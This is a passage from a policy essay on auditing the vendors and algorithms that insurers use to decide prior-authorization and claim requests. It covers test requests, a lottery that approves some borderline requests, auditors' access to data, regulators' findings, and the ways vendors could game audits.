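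Software errors also repeat. In one case from the HHS OIG audit, an insurer refused a $108 physiotherapy bill because its system chose the wrong tax number for the provider. The insurer then found that the same fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. When an auditor traces a wrongful denial to software, the vendor should have to find and correct the other cases the fault affected.

Replaying old requests tests the software but not the people who review its output. To test both, the buyer can send invented requests through the normal channel in matched pairs, with the same medical evidence but one different detail, such as the price or how often the doctor's office appeals. If the vendor refuses 30 of 100 expensive versions and 15 of the 100 cheaper ones, the price is probably influencing its decisions. Another set of pairs could vary only the software's recommendation, to test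 how closely reviewers follow it.

Invented requests take reviewers' time away from real patients, and submitting them without permission could look like fraud. The contract should allow them, limit their number and ensure they don't count towards the vendor's fees. The buyer also has to make them realistic, because a vendor that can recognise a test can treat it more carefully than a real request.

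An auditor can use logs of thresholds and prompts to reconstruct past decisions. The auditor can pick 100 decisions, load the recorded software version and settings, and check whether the software gives the same scores. If it doesn't, the log may be missing a change. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the vendor also needs to save their original output.

### Approving some borderline requests at random

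None of these checks measures what would have happened to a patient if the vendor had approved a refused request. To find out, a buyer could approve a small random share of the borderline requests that the vendor was about to refuse. The random selection should happen after the reviewer has decided but before the letter goes out, so that only chance determines which of these requests are approved.

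Suppose a vendor is about to refuse 12,000 borderline requests in a year, and a lottery approves 5 percent of them, or 600. Within six months, 10 percent of the refused patients and 7 percent of the approved patients go to hospital. Chance would rarely produce such a difference between groups of this size, but it easily could if the lottery had approved only 50 requests. Auditors should compare patients by the group the lottery assigned them to, even if some refused patients later win an appeal.

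The same lottery would give the buyer a much better baseline for savings, because it would show how much other care the refused patients later need.

The main drawback is the cost. At $4,000 each, 600 approvals could cost $2.4 million, though the buyer owed some of that anyway for requests that met the rules. A smaller buyer might have to share a trial with others or limit it to cheaper services.

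The lottery also raises ethical problems. Two patients with equally strong requests would get different answers by luck, and an unnecessary operation can injure someone. However, the lottery never takes treatment away from anyone, and each approved patient still decides with their own doctor whether to have the treatment. The buyer should exclude risky procedures and get approval from an independent ethics committee. Medicare normally pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", so a public programme might need to limit the lottery to requests on which doctors honestly disagree, or get special legal authority.

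### What auditors need to see

Vendors may object that an audit exposes patients' records and trade secrets, but removing data to protect privacy can ruin the audit. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and the other health coverage. The auditor's task was fairly simple: to check whether a model's results differed between groups of people. When the auditor had individual records, common ways of reducing or anonymising the data could greatly increase the audit's error.

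Claim review needs even more detail, since a doctor can't judge a request without clinical notes. But the insurer or agency that hired the vendor usually has a right to those records, so it can share them with an auditor under the same privacy rules.

Trade secrecy is a weak reason to refuse the basic checks. An auditor can measure the error rate from the files and decisions, without seeing the software's code. Replaying old requests requires running the software, but the vendor can allow this on its own computers. Only the prompts, thresholds and training data are likely to be sensitive. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team inspect such material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a summary, while the company's board and sometimes regulators would get the full report.

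Not everything should be published, because a doctor's office that knows the exact prompt could write its requests to satisfy the software, whether or not the patient needs the treatment.

At present, outsiders often see very little. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 13 disputes over health care algorithms and rates how much evidence was available in each:

| Access to evidence | Disputes | Reached a result | Still going on |
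|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Partial | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| None | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In one case the owner modified its algorithm, and in another an agency suspended the algorithm. The pattern suggests that evidence helps, but the sample is tiny, and several of the unresolved disputes are newer. The lawsuit over UnitedHealth's algorithm for nursing-home stays had partial access, while a dispute over Aetna's prior authorization decisions had none.

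In some cases, the evidence may not exist. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reports that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of state regulators, scheduled a 12-state pilot of a questionnaire on insurers' AI for January to September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *NAIC Intensifies AI Regulatory Focus*. The law firm also reports the NAIC's position that existing insurance law applies whether a person, an algorithm or an outside vendor makes the decision. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the questionnaire gives regulators a common way to gather evidence and is not a certification or rating. The answers could reveal that an insurer has never measured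 its vendor's accuracy, but someone would still have to read the files to measure it.

Foley & Lardner's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* advises insurers in the pilot to "lock down confidentiality and trade secret protection". Such protection is reasonable for a prompt or a model, but a vendor's error rate is hardly a trade secret, and regulators could require its publication.

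Regulators also need to know which vendor made each decision. In its June 2026 review of nursing-facility requests, HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14 percent, while insurers that decided for themselves denied 11 percent and other contractors 9 percent. Insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures suggest that auditors should check naviHealth's denials first, though they don't measure how many were wrongful. HHS OIG asked CMS to collect data on every request, including the contractor's name. If CMS also recorded how the insurer pays each contractor, researchers could compare error rates under different kinds of pay.

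### How a vendor could game the audit

The simplest way for a vendor to game an audit is to fix the sampled files before the auditor reads them. In the HHS OIG audit, insurers reversed some denials only after the government asked for the records. That helped those patients, but if a vendor could erase errors this way, its measured error rate would fall without helping wrongly denied patients outside the sample. The buyer should keep its own daily copy of all requests and decisions and draw the sample from that. A denial that the vendor reverses after learning of the audit should still count as an error.

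A vendor could also take more care with the services that auditors check most often. Regular random samples from every service limit this, even if the auditor concentrates on a few. Or the vendor could avoid formal denials by repeatedly asking for more paperwork until the doctor gives up, which is another reason to sample withdrawn requests.

Auditors need checking too. Paying them for each wrongful denial they find would give them a reason to object to correct denials. A fixed fee avoids that but rewards quick reading, so a second panel should re-read a random share of their files, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Gujarat's pay for accuracy is harder to copy, because two careful doctors can disagree about the same patient, while two pollution meters normally give similar readings. A bonus for matching the second panel would give auditors a reason to guess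 what most doctors would say. Limiting the bonus to files on which the second panel is unanimous would be safer.
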